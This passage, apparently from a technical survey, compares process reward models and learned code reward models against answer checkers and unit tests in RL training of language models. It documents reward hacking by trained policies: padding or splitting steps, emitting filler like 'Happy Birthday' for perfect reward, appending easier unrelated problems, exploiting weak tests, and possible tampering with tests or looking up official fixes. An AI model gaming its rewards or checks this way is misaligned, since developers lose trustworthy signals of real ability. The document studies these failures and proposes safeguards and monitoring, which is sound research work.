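| OK | 0.2 | −0.3 | | 0 |
| Total | 2.8 | −0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

With summed scores, padding raises the total from 2.4 to 2.8. With delta the total stays at 0.9, and with clip it falls from 0 to −0.6. A fixed penalty per step and length normalisation, two more familiar remedies, were less reliable. When Gao, Xu and colleagues padded correct solutions, the padded version could still score higher under either one.

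Clip and delta clearly prevented the damage, but it is less clear that the process reward model then added anything, since the best version beat the checker alone by only 0.9 points. The largest gain in the paper, from 52.8% to 81.2% on MATH for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct with sampled answers, is misleading because the starting policy tended to produce strange characters when sampled. With greedy decoding, the gain was 0.08 points.

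### Crediting the worst step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trained a process reward model that was good at choosing answers and finding errors. Choosing among 1,024 answers per problem, it raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH from 42.4% to 62.6%, compared with 57.4% for majority voting. It also slightly beat the best previous score on ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions in which a model has to find the first wrong step. But when the researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the reward model's summed scores, the run collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the policy averaged about 30% on five benchmarks, down from 39.5% before training.

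One policy trained with a process reward model learned to plan solutions without solving anything. One proposed explanation is a mismatch between how step rewards are used in selection and in training. Selection usually judges a solution by its lowest-scoring step, whereas reinforcement learning usually adds the rewards up, so good steps can make up for a wrong one. Steps that only planned the solution scored well and carried little risk of error, so the policy learned to produce those.

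Their method, called PURE, uses the minimum instead. If step w has the lowest score, the return credited to step t is

G_t = min(r_t, …, r_n) for t ≤ w, and 0 for t > w

To get this from ordinary code that sums rewards, they multiply each score by a weight:

r*_i = r_i × exp(−r_i / T) / Σ_j exp(−r_j / T)

With a small T (they used 0.1), nearly all the weight falls on the worst step. In the example above, the three-step solution would receive 0.7 and the padded one 0.2.

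The table shows average accuracy on the five benchmarks, using the best checkpoint of each run. In the last column, only a tenth of the training problems had known answers.

| Policy | Start | Process reward model | Checked answers | Process reward model and some checked answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 45.6% | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 49.3% | 48.3% | 53.3% |
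| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.3% | 40.6% | 43.3% |

The process reward model alone did about as well as a checker that had the answer to every problem, and it reached the same MATH-500 accuracy in about 30% of the training steps. Adding a few checked answers helped more, although the 53.3% result depends heavily on AMC23, a contest set of 40 problems. Without AMC23, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's scores under the three rewards are within a point of each other. For the other two policies, the mixed reward still leads by about 2.5 to 3.5 points.

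Using the minimum step score as the reward postponed exploitation but didn't prevent it. Every run that relied on the process reward model alone eventually failed, the one with Qwen2.5-Math-7B around training step 270. The policy began to write "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The reward model scores each step from the text up to that point, so the score doesn't reflect whether a solution follows. A single harmless sentence that scores 0.95 therefore earns a higher reward than an actual solution whose weakest step scores 0.7.

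The choice of baseline caused another failure. When Cheng and colleagues compared each solution with the average reward per step in its group, solutions with more steps were penalized more, and the policy learned to write each solution as one very long step, which defeats the purpose of scoring steps separately.

### Reward models that write out their checks

*ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a reward model is harder to fool when it explains its verdict. It compared three generative reward models built on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. One gave only a verdict on the whole solution, another judged each step first, and the third also explained each judgement. To label the training data without an answer key, a 32-billion-parameter model checked each solution 16 times, and a majority vote decided whether each step was correct.

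At first, all three reward models failed when used to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B. With the two that judged solution steps, the training reward reached a perfect 1.0 within 50 to 100 training steps, while accuracy on MATH-500 and AIME fell close to zero. The verdict-only model failed at about training step 400. By then, the policy had learned to follow its attempt at the assigned problem with an unrelated problem it could solve, and the reward model graded the unrelated problem instead.

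A format rule stopped this by rewarding a response only if it had one answer section and one boxed result, with nothing after the answer. With this rule, the reward model that generated explanations of its judgements produced the best policy, which averaged 47.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for a policy trained with checked answers. The lead holds when each problem gets 16 answers (45.2% against 41.4%). A run with random rewards stayed at its starting accuracy. Part of the advantage may come from the larger models behind the reward, which contain more mathematical knowledge than the policy.

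Selecting the reward model by ProcessBench score would have led to a different choice. The version without explanations scored higher, with an F1 of 67.5 against 65.7, but the policy trained with it averaged only 44.1%.

Putting the step judgements directly into the reward opened new loopholes. One version was

reward = 0.6 × verdict + 0.4 × (correct steps / all steps)

If one of four steps is wrong, the second part of the reward is worth 0.30. Splitting the three correct steps into 19 raises it to 0.38 without fixing the error. The policy learned to do this, and a problem it solved in 19 steps early in training later took 39. Another version divided each step's reward by the number of steps, and the policy learned to write the whole solution as one step.

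### Weaknesses that static tests missed

*Reward Under Attack* tests process reward models in several ways, and the results before and after training disagree. The researchers first reworded stored solutions without changing the mathematics. The scores of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and a 7-billion-parameter Skywork model barely moved, which suggests that neither is very sensitive to style. The researchers also searched for strings of tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. The search worked very well against a 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork model but failed against the Qwen model.

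They then used the Qwen reward model and the smaller Skywork reward model to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME 2024 problems. Although the Qwen reward model had resisted the search, the policy learned to exploit it in less than 100 training steps. The policy wrote one sentence announcing that it would solve the problem step by step, and it earned a perfect reward with 0% accuracy. The reward was the lowest step score, so this is the same weakness that PURE has.

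With the Skywork model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 while accuracy never passed 4%. To find out what the policy had learned, the researchers reworded its solutions to AIME 2025 problems, and the average reward fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The starting policy's average was 0.246, so rewording removed 43% of the 0.395 gain. The other 57% could come from better reasoning or from wrong steps that the reward model scores highly in any wording.

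A reward model can thus pass a rewording test on ordinary solutions even when a policy trained with a similar reward model learns to rely on wording that scores well. The low accuracy on AIME is weaker evidence, because the problems are so hard for a policy of this size that even a perfect reward might have improved it little.

In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) used the same Qwen reward model and policy on easier problems. They rewarded each solution with the product of its step scores. The policy scored 31.2% on GSM8K, while one trained with a rule-based checker scored 71.1%. The harm depended heavily on the policy, since a 7-billion-parameter policy scored 92.0% with the product reward and 92.3% with the checker.

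In their plots of stored solutions, the product separates correct solutions from incorrect ones fairly well on MATH-500, but it gives many correct solutions a low score on harder problem sets. A developer who had tested the reward model only on MATH-500 would have overestimated it.

### Limiting where the reward model has influence

Agrawal and colleagues wanted step scores mainly for problems on which a checker can't help. Their 1.5-billion-parameter policy failed every sampled answer on 45.6% of the MATH training problems, and still on 39.9% after an epoch of GRPO. Their method, VeriGate, uses the checker alone whenever a group contains both correct and incorrect answers. Only when every answer is wrong does it turn to the process reward model. It then gives each step the sum of its own score and all later ones:

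c_j = r_j + r_(j+1) + … + r_S

where S is the number of steps. To get each step's advantage, VeriGate normalises these sums across the group, as GRPO does with rewards.

| Reward for the 1.5-billion-parameter policy | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Checker | 71.1% | 39.8% |
| Product of step scores | 31.2% | 14.2% |
| Product of step scores, only when all answers fail | 71.0% | 39.6% |
| VeriGate's step advantages on every problem | 67.7% | 34.0% |
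| VeriGate | 72.1% | 41.6% |

The restriction provides most of the protection, and it was enough to make even the product of step scores work. The gains over the checker are modest. For the larger policy, the average score rises by 1.6 points. The paper reports an average improvement of about 12% because it averages relative gains, the largest of which comes from one extra AIME problem. For the smaller policy, Dr. GRPO with only a checker did better on MATH-500, at 44.4%.

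A second reward model, Math-Shepherd, also scored the answers to hard problems. Answers from the policy trained on the product averaged 0.51 with the original reward model and 0.03 with Math-Shepherd, a clear sign that the policy had exploited the original model. VeriGate's answers averaged 0.20 and 0.14, respectively. But the two policies were correct equally rarely, so a better score from a second reward model doesn't prove that a policy is better at mathematics.

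*Cliff* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses an ordinary language model as a teacher. The teacher judges whether each solution is correct and marks only the first mistake in each wrong one, rather than scoring every step. In the version that worked best, tokens before the mistake get an advantage of zero and those after it get the usual negative advantage. The method then subtracts the average advantage over all tokens in the group.

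In a group of four equally long answers, one of them correct, GRPO assigns an advantage of 1.73 to each token of the correct answer and −0.58 to each token of the others. If each wrong answer goes wrong 60% of the way through, Cliff assigns 1.47 to the tokens of the correct answer, −0.26 to those before the error in each wrong answer, and −0.84 to those from the error onward. The policy still learns to avoid the wrong answers, but most of the penalty falls on the part that caused the failure.

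On four mathematics benchmarks, Cliff raised the average accuracy of a Qwen3-4B policy from 61.7% with GRPO to between 63.7% and 65.7%, depending on the teacher. Using the teacher only to judge whole solutions gave 61.2% to 62.4%, so the gain came from locating the mistake. Rewarding the correct steps before the mistake made results worse. At the highest setting of this reward, average answer length grew from 1,506 to 1,959 tokens and accuracy fell by 1.7 points, probably because the policy could get more reward by extending the correct part of a solution.

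The teacher doesn't have to be very precise. With a correct solution to compare against, two open models placed the first mistake an average of three to four sentences away from where human annotators did. But the researchers normally used a teacher's marks only on problems the teacher had solved correctly. Without this filter, a Phi-4-mini policy with the weakest teacher averaged 48.3%, below the 49.8% it reached with plain GRPO.

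### Rule-based or learned rewards

DeepSeek-R1 made rule-based rewards the usual choice for mathematics. Gupta and Joshi explain that these rewards are appealing because they take little compute, they need no human labels, and researchers widely assumed that they were hard to game. Cheng and colleagues report that DeepSeek's paper on R1 also classed process reward models as an unsuccessful attempt, and they cite the paper for the danger that policies will exploit neural rewards. Gupta and Joshi also note that a fixed process reward model becomes less accurate as the policy changes.

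Later results show that this judgement was too broad. PURE matched a checker without using any answer key, and the best ScalePRM policy beat one. These results matter most for problems without known answers. As a safeguard, each successful method limits how much a solution can gain from extra steps, enforces a strict format, or lets checked answers settle whether a solution is right. A developer with a full answer key has to weigh the extra resources a learned reward needs against gains over a checker that have mostly been a few points.

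### Signs to log during training

Each of these failures would have been visible in simple measurements of the policy's answers.

| What to log | Warning sign | What the policy may be doing |
|---|---|---|
| Steps per solution | A steady rise | Padding, or splitting easy steps |
| Steps per solution | A fall towards one or zero | Merging steps, or not solving the problem |
| Answer length and share of answers cut off | A rise among answers marked correct | Repeating text after solving the problem |
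| Repetition | A rise among answers marked correct | The same |
| Proxy reward and checked accuracy | Reward rises while accuracy stalls or falls | Exploiting the reward model |
| Final answers per response | More than one, or text after the answer | Appending an easier problem |
| Reward before and after rewording | A growing gap | Copying a style that the reward model prefers |

Length and repetition need to be plotted separately for correct and incorrect answers. In one PURE run with extra weight on the process rewards, incorrect answers were longer and more repetitive than correct ones for hundreds of steps without harm. At step 361, answers that the checker accepted also became repetitive, and training collapsed by step 365. Cheng and colleagues tried giving such answers no reward, but the policy learned to repeat itself in ways that their repetition measure did not detect. It is therefore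 safer to keep at least one measure of repetition out of the reward.

Longer answers alone are not a reason to stop a run, since Cliff's best policy wrote about 18% more than the GRPO policy and was more accurate. The most important comparison is still between proxy reward and checked accuracy, even when the training problems have no known answers. Because a collapse can take only five steps, the developer should log the measures that take little compute at every step and save checkpoints often.

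## Code reward models compared with unit tests

On coding tasks, the natural control for a policy trained with a learned reward model is a policy trained on unit test results. Where good tests exist, a reward model is worth using only if the policy it trains performs at least as well as the one trained on the tests.

A reward model could do better than unit tests where the tests are weak or missing, or where every sampled program fails them, since it can still rank the failed attempts. *CodeScaler* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of weak tests from rStarCoder, a synthetic dataset. The task is to count the ways of planting a flowerbed for n up to 30, but the tests stop at n = 9. A program that tries every arrangement passes them all, though it is far too slow for larger values.

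A reward model has to judge a program without running it, and one wrong character can break code that looks correct. Earlier reward models had mostly fallen short of unit tests. One earlier attempt, AceCoder (Zeng and colleagues, 2025), generated test cases automatically, used them to label programs, and trained reward models called AceCodeRM on the labels. According to Zhu and colleagues, no learned reward before theirs had been shown to outperform rewards from running the code in reinforcement learning.

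### How CodeScaler works

Zhu and colleagues began with Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B (SkyworkRM), a general-purpose reward model, and trained it further on pairs of programs. They collected the programs while training Qwen3-8B-Base with unit tests for 250 steps on DeepCoder, a set of 24,000 problems with verified tests, and discarded those from the first 100 steps. A program that passed every test counted as better than one that failed any, which gave 52,574 pairs. They also added examples in which the worse program solved a different problem, so that a policy could not earn reward with irrelevant code.

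Two safeguards apply when a policy trains on the scores. A response must contain exactly one block of code, and the code must be syntactically valid. Otherwise the reward is 0. For valid code with a raw score of z, the reward is

ln(1 + e^z)

which is always above 0. Without this step, a valid program with a score of −2 would earn less than a response with no usable code. With it, the program earns 0.13, while a score of 5 stays almost unchanged at 5.01. This matters most at the start of training, when about 32% of the policy's programs had negative scores.

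The researchers trained two policies with GRPO on DeepCoder and on two synthetic datasets, KodCode and rStarCoder, whose tests language models helped generate. Each cell of the table lists the score of the policy trained on unit tests, then the score of the one trained with CodeScaler. CodeContests and CodeForces are sets of competition problems.

| Policy and training set | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests | MBPP | CodeForces | Average |
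|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, DeepCoder | 23.6 / 24.8 | 32.0 / 33.9 | 76.0 / 75.9 | 16.4 / 19.6 | 37.0 / 38.6 |
| 8B, KodCode | 21.4 / 23.1 | 27.9 / 29.3 | 73.2 / 76.4 | 11.6 / 12.2 | 33.5 / 35.3 |
| 8B, rStarCoder | 23.3 / 24.5 | 29.4 / 30.8 | 75.8 / 73.1 | 13.2 / 16.0 | 35.4 / 36.1 |
| 14B, DeepCoder | 25.9 / 27.6 | 34.3 / 39.3 | 75.5 / 81.6 | 20.8 / 24.9 | 39.1 / 43.3 |
| 14B, KodCode | 26.1 / 27.8 | 32.3 / 32.9 | 78.4 / 81.9 | 14.1 / 15.2 | 37.7 / 39.4 |
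| 14B, rStarCoder | 27.2 / 27.5 | 33.3 / 32.6 | 77.5 / 82.3 | 15.7 / 20.0 | 38.4 / 40.6 |

(Scores are percentages, averaged over eight programs per problem. Before training, the 8B policy averaged 25.0 and the 14B policy 31.8.)

CodeScaler has the higher average in all six comparisons and the higher score in 21 of the 24 individual ones. This consistency is more convincing than any single margin, because many of the margins are small and the paper doesn't report how much results vary between training seeds. For example, a 1.9-point lead on the 239-problem CodeContests sample is about five problems.

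The next table compares reward models by the average score of the 8B policy after training on DeepCoder. For reference, unit tests gave 37.0.

| Reward model | Policy after training | Best-of-8 | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkyworkRM-8B | 29.3 | 41.2 | 81.5 |
| AceCodeRM-7B | 33.2 | 40.5 | 72.2 |
| CodeScaler-1.7B | 35.4 | 38.2 | 78.8 |
| CodeScaler-4B | 37.2 | 39.8 | 82.9 |
| CodeScaler-8B | 38.6 | 44.2 | 84.1 |

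Of the five reward models, SkyworkRM was the second-best at choosing among eight programs (best-of-8) and the worst for training, though the eight programs came from a different policy than the one being trained. A developer who had screened the models by best-of-8 would have kept SkyworkRM and dropped CodeScaler-1.7B, which trained a much better policy.

The comparison is a little unfair to SkyworkRM, because its run didn't use CodeScaler's two safeguards. Adding them raised the average of the policy trained with SkyworkRM from 29.3 to 32.0, so the safeguards account for less than a third of CodeScaler's lead and the new training data for the rest. AceCodeRM probably ran without them too. The 14B policy trained with AceCodeRM scored 38.2, 0.9 points below the one trained with unit tests, so a similar gain would have put it ahead.

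CodeScaler also held up in a longer run. Over 650 steps, the proxy reward and accuracy both kept rising, with no sign of overoptimisation.

### Where CodeScaler's advantage comes from

CodeScaler runs no tests while a policy trains, but everything it learned about correct code in this project came from tests, and it also needed an earlier policy trained on those tests. On KodCode and rStarCoder, it therefore adds information from DeepCoder's better tests, which the control doesn't have. A developer who already has DeepCoder's tests may not need the reward model, because the 8B policy trained on DeepCoder with plain unit tests averaged 37.0, more than CodeScaler achieved on either synthetic set.

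In one of the paper's ablations, training with the reward model beat training with unit tests only when the reward model's labels came from better tests. The researchers trained a second version of the reward model on programs labelled by KodCode's weaker tests, then used both versions to train the 8B policy on rStarCoder. Averaged over LiveCodeBench, CodeContests and CodeForces, the policy scored 23.7 with the original reward model, 21.2 with the second version and 22.0 with rStarCoder's own unit tests.

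That is still useful, because good tests for one set of problems can then help with another. To test this, Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o write 20,000 new problems without tests and added them to DeepCoder. The 8B policy reached 39.6, which the abstract describes as a gain of 14.6 points "without requiring any test cases". It reached 38.6 with DeepCoder alone, so the new problems added about one point. Training with SkyworkRM collapsed on the larger set, and the policy trained with AceCodeRM got steadily worse.

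CodeScaler also tends to err in favor of longer programs, a bias that a policy might learn to exploit. On DeepCoder problems, it ranked a correct program above an incorrect one 87.9% of the time, but its incorrect top choices were 28% longer than its correct ones. In one case, it gave a score of 7.5 to an incorrect program of 661 characters and 4.0 to a correct one of 278. This bias didn't cause training to collapse in the 650-step run, but it could in longer runs or with stronger policies.

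### Discrimination and calibration

Reward models have a bigger opening on real software projects, where tests take longer to run and often check the wrong thing. *SWE-RM* describes a reward model for this setting. It reads the full record of an attempt to fix an issue, including every command and edit, and answers YES or NO to whether the attempt succeeded. Its score is

P(YES) / [P(YES) + P(NO)]

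It learned from about 100,000 attempts, again labelled by tests.

The researchers compared two early versions of the reward model, A and B. When choosing the best of several attempts (best-of-n), A raised the success rate by 4.7 points and B by 4.5. But a policy trained with A improved smoothly, while one trained with B became unstable and collapsed. The versions differed in two properties that best-of-n hardly measures.

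AUC (area under the curve) measures discrimination, or how well a verifier separates correct answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half.

| Answer | First verifier | Second verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Correct | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Wrong | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Wrong | 0.1 | 0.7 |

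Both verifiers give their highest score to the same correct answer, so they perform equally well under best-of-4. The first scores the correct answer above the wrong one in all four pairs, for an AUC of 1. The second does so in only two pairs, for an AUC of 0.5, which is no better than chance. Its scores average 0.675, with the second correct answer below that and both wrong answers above it, so training would discourage that correct answer and reinforce both wrong ones.

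The other property is calibration, meaning that scores match the share of answers that are correct. Of the answers that score 0.7, about 70% should be correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers into bins by score and averages the gap between each bin's mean score and its share of correct answers, weighting each bin by its size. If 6 of 10 answers that score 0.9 are correct, and 6 of 30 answers that score 0.2 are correct, the gaps are 0.3 and 0, so the ECE is (10 × 0.3 + 30 × 0) / 40 = 0.075.

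Version A's AUC was 0.095 higher than B's, and its calibration error was about a third as large. Because discrimination, calibration and training data all differed between the versions, the experiment can't show whether discrimination or calibration caused the collapse. Discrimination seems more likely, because halving every score could ruin a reward model's calibration without changing the advantages GRPO computes. Calibration matters more when a developer adds the score to another reward, because the score's scale then determines its weight in the total.

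Even AUC can mislead when it is calculated across tasks. SWE-RM pooled 32 attempts at each of 500 tasks, so a verifier could raise its AUC just by giving high scores to every attempt at an easy task. GRPO compares only answers to the same prompt, so distinguishing easy tasks from hard ones does not help in training. Calculating AUC separately for each problem and then averaging avoids this.

The training data affected calibration and separation more than selection. Changing the ratio of successful to failed attempts from 2:1 to 1:4 lowered best-of-32 accuracy with one policy only slightly, from 62.0% to 61.6%, but more than doubled the calibration error, from 0.080 to 0.185. Gains in selection levelled off at around 25,000 examples, while calibration and separation continued to improve with more data.

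### Adding a reward model to execution

The final version of SWE-RM improved training most when the researchers combined it with unit tests. Attempts that passed the tests earned their SWE-RM score plus 1, those that failed earned the score alone, and unfinished ones earned the score minus 0.5. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, a passing attempt earns at least as much as a failing one, and the score mainly determines the order within each category.

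On SWE-bench Verified, the policy trained with this combination solved 54.8% of the tasks, compared with 51.8% for one trained on tests alone. The difference is 15 of 500 tasks, each attempted once, so it could be partly luck. But the combination also led by 1.5 to 2.5 points on four other software benchmarks.

With SWE-RM as the only reward, the policy improved faster at first than with unit tests but finished with a lower score on SWE-bench Verified. On the other four benchmarks, its scores were within 1.3 points of those from tests. A less accurate reward model, trained on only 5,000 examples, led to scores 8 to 15 points lower than tests did. SWE-RM therefore performed about as well as tests when it replaced them, and better only when combined with them. CodeScaler's results are more favourable to learned rewards, but they come from short, self-contained problems.

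### Weak tests in the control run

If the control's tests accept wrong programs, a reward model may beat the control only because the tests are weak. Interpreting the comparison therefore depends partly on how much weak tests hurt a policy, and two recent experiments produced different results on this.

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 MBPP tasks using either the original tests, about three per task, or the extra tests from MBPP+, about 105 per task. Everything else was the same, with five seeds per set of tests and 400 GRPO steps. Zhang then used the extra tests to grade both groups of policies on 292 new tasks.

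The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but the policies trained on them were only 0.20 points worse on new tasks (90% interval −0.42 to 0.74). This is well within the 1.5-point margin that Zhang had set in advance for calling the difference small. The loss could still be about 0.7 points, which would be a third of the average gain from training, since both groups improved by only about two points.

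The policy could have learned to exploit persistent errors like these, but false positives didn't become a larger share of the rewarded programs during training. The untrained model already produced most of the same wrong outputs. Two other small models showed a similar pattern.

The extra tests had errors too. Of the 2,821 apparent false positives, only about 48% were definitely wrong programs.

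Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic-SWE*, found a much larger effect on real software projects. Among 17,861 training tasks, they found 5,351 where a plausible but wrong change passed every test. They strengthened the tests for most of these, then trained Qwen3.5-4B on the same 4,889 tasks with either the original or the stronger tests. The policy trained with the stronger tests solved 59.1% of SWE-bench Verified problems at step 200, while the one trained with the original tests never exceeded 55.5% in 350 steps. The policy trained with the original tests also appeared to master more of its training tasks (40.9% against 29.0% by step 250), because wrong solutions counted as successes.

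The two results are compatible. Every task in the second experiment had tests known to accept a wrong solution, compared with 77 of Zhang's 250. The second experiment also used a larger policy and harder tasks, and training produced bigger gains, so there was more improvement that could be lost. But Liu and colleagues ran most of their comparisons with a single seed, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

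Before training, a developer can use Zhang's audit to measure how often a task's unit tests accept wrong programs. The audit samples 16 programs per task from the starting policy and records the share of programs passing the original tests that fail a stronger set. This share predicted which tasks would later reward wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Policies that can run commands may also tamper with the tests or look up the official fix, so the grader has to run where they can't reach it.

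The control's training recipe also needs checking, because beating a control trained with an unstable recipe doesn't show that a reward model is better than unit tests at their best. Liu and colleagues tested their recipe on 160 tasks that the policy could already solve occasionally, since a sound recipe should teach it nearly all of them. Two public recipes reached about 70% reward and then became unstable. After they corrected how the recipe assigned rewards and handled model updates, it reached 95.8%.

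### Partial credit for passing some tests

Execution can also give a denser reward, such as the share of tests a program passes. If a reward model's main advantage were its finer scores, this pass-rate reward should provide some of the same benefit. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, compared pass-rate rewards with all-or-nothing rewards on 403 test problems from LiveCodeBench and LeetCode.

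| Policy and algorithm | Pass@1, all-or-nothing | Pass@1, partial credit | Pass@16, all-or-nothing | Pass@16, partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

Partial credit sped up early training in the first setting, but by the end it made little difference to pass@1, except with Qwen3-4B, where it lowered the score by 2.2 points. It lowered pass@16 by 1.7 to 2.3 points every time. Giving harder tests more weight, or starting with partial credit and switching to all-or-nothing later, didn't clearly help either.

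The rewards were denser, and 47% of the programs in groups with unequal rewards earned a reward between 0 and 1. But a program that passes more tests isn't necessarily closer to a solution. One problem in the paper is to replace each number in a grid with the product of all the others. A program that multiplies everything into one enormous number and then divides passes 84% of the tests before it runs out of time. Another program has nearly the right method and one logical error, but it passes fewer tests, so training can push the policy away from it.

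To see how often partial credit rewards the wrong programs, the researchers took 392 tasks on which no sampled program passed every test and had DeepSeek-R1 sort the failures into fixable attempts and wrong approaches. On 57% of the tasks, partial credit encouraged at least one wrong approach while discouraging at least one fixable attempt. This figure depends on one model's judgement, but it agrees with a direct measurement, in which a single training step on such a group of programs hardly changed the probability of a known correct solution.

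This weakens Zhu and colleagues' explanation that CodeScaler's gains come from its dense scores. Dense scores help only if failing programs with higher scores are closer to working. CodeScaler's scores may meet this condition better than a count of passed tests does, but nobody has measured them in the same way.

Zhu and colleagues tested partial credit in the labels for their reward model. Counting a program as good if it passed more than 70% of the tests lowered the 8B policy's average from 38.6 to 37.9. The whole loss came from MBPP, and the policy scored higher with the looser labels on CodeContests and CodeForces. All-or-nothing rewards are still the safer choice for the control run.

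### Cheaper checks that run no code

A reward model should also beat simpler rewards that don't need execution. Ouyang and colleagues compared five rewards on the hardest part of AceCoder's training data. The table shows how many points each reward changed a policy's average score on HumanEval+, MBPP+ and LiveCodeBench.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Seed-Coder-8B | DiffuCoder-7B | Dream-Coder-7B |
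|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct format | −1.1 | −0.3 | −1.7 | −1.7 |
| Valid syntax | −0.6 | −0.3 | −7.8 | −0.1 |
| Similarity to a reference program | −2.0 | +0.4 | −1.9 | −0.7 |
| Static checks | −2.1 | +0.2 | +1.1 | +2.3 |
| Execution | +0.6 | +0.4 | −1.4 | +1.1 |

Format and syntax rewards never raised this average. Rewarding valid syntax severely reduced DiffuCoder's performance, perhaps because code can be valid and still do nothing useful. CodeScaler uses the same kind of check more safely, as a condition for receiving any reward rather than as the reward itself.

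Static checks beat execution for both diffusion models, and the researchers recommend them as an alternative that needs less compute. Execution roughly doubled training time for the other two models. But execution was a weak control in this table. It improved no policy by more than 1.1 points and made one worse, so another reward could beat it here without being much good. In the CodeScaler experiments, by contrast, unit tests improved the policies by 6 to 12 points. Before claiming that a reward model beats execution, a developer should report how much execution improved the starting policy.

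### What a win over unit tests means

If a policy trained with a reward model solves more LiveCodeBench problems than one trained on unit tests, that is good evidence that it learned from the reward model to write programs that pass new tests on new problems. Hidden tests determine both scores, and if this scoring favours either policy, it should favour the one trained to pass tests.

A policy's benchmark score is limited evidence that its programs are correct. CodeScaler and SWE-RM were both trained on test results, so they may have learned to give high scores to programs with flaws that tests commonly miss, such as running too slowly on large inputs. A benchmark with the same gaps will count those programs as correct. A developer can check for this by grading the policy trained with the reward model and the one trained with unit tests on extended tests not used in training or in labelling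 the reward model's data.

The win also isn't evidence about qualities that tests don't measure. In *Themis*, Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) trained reward models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters to score code on five criteria: correctness, speed, memory use, readability and security. They used more than 350,000 pairs of programs, and their benchmark covers eight programming languages. The paper's four research questions concern how accurately the models rank code, whether the criteria interfere with each other, how well the models transfer to new languages, and how robust they are when ranking many programs. None concerns how well a policy performs after being trained with these models.

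A test-based benchmark would be a poor way to find out whether a policy had learned to write safer or more readable code. Such a policy could score the same as the control, or lower, and still be the better choice for real projects. The developer would need to add a security analysis, timed runs on large inputs, or reviews by programmers who don't know which policy wrote the code.

The result also applies only to the tests used in the control run. If the reward model learned from better tests than the control used, the comparison mixes the benefit of learned scores with the benefit of better tests. An extra control run that trains a policy directly on the problems and tests behind the reward model's labels can separate the two benefits.
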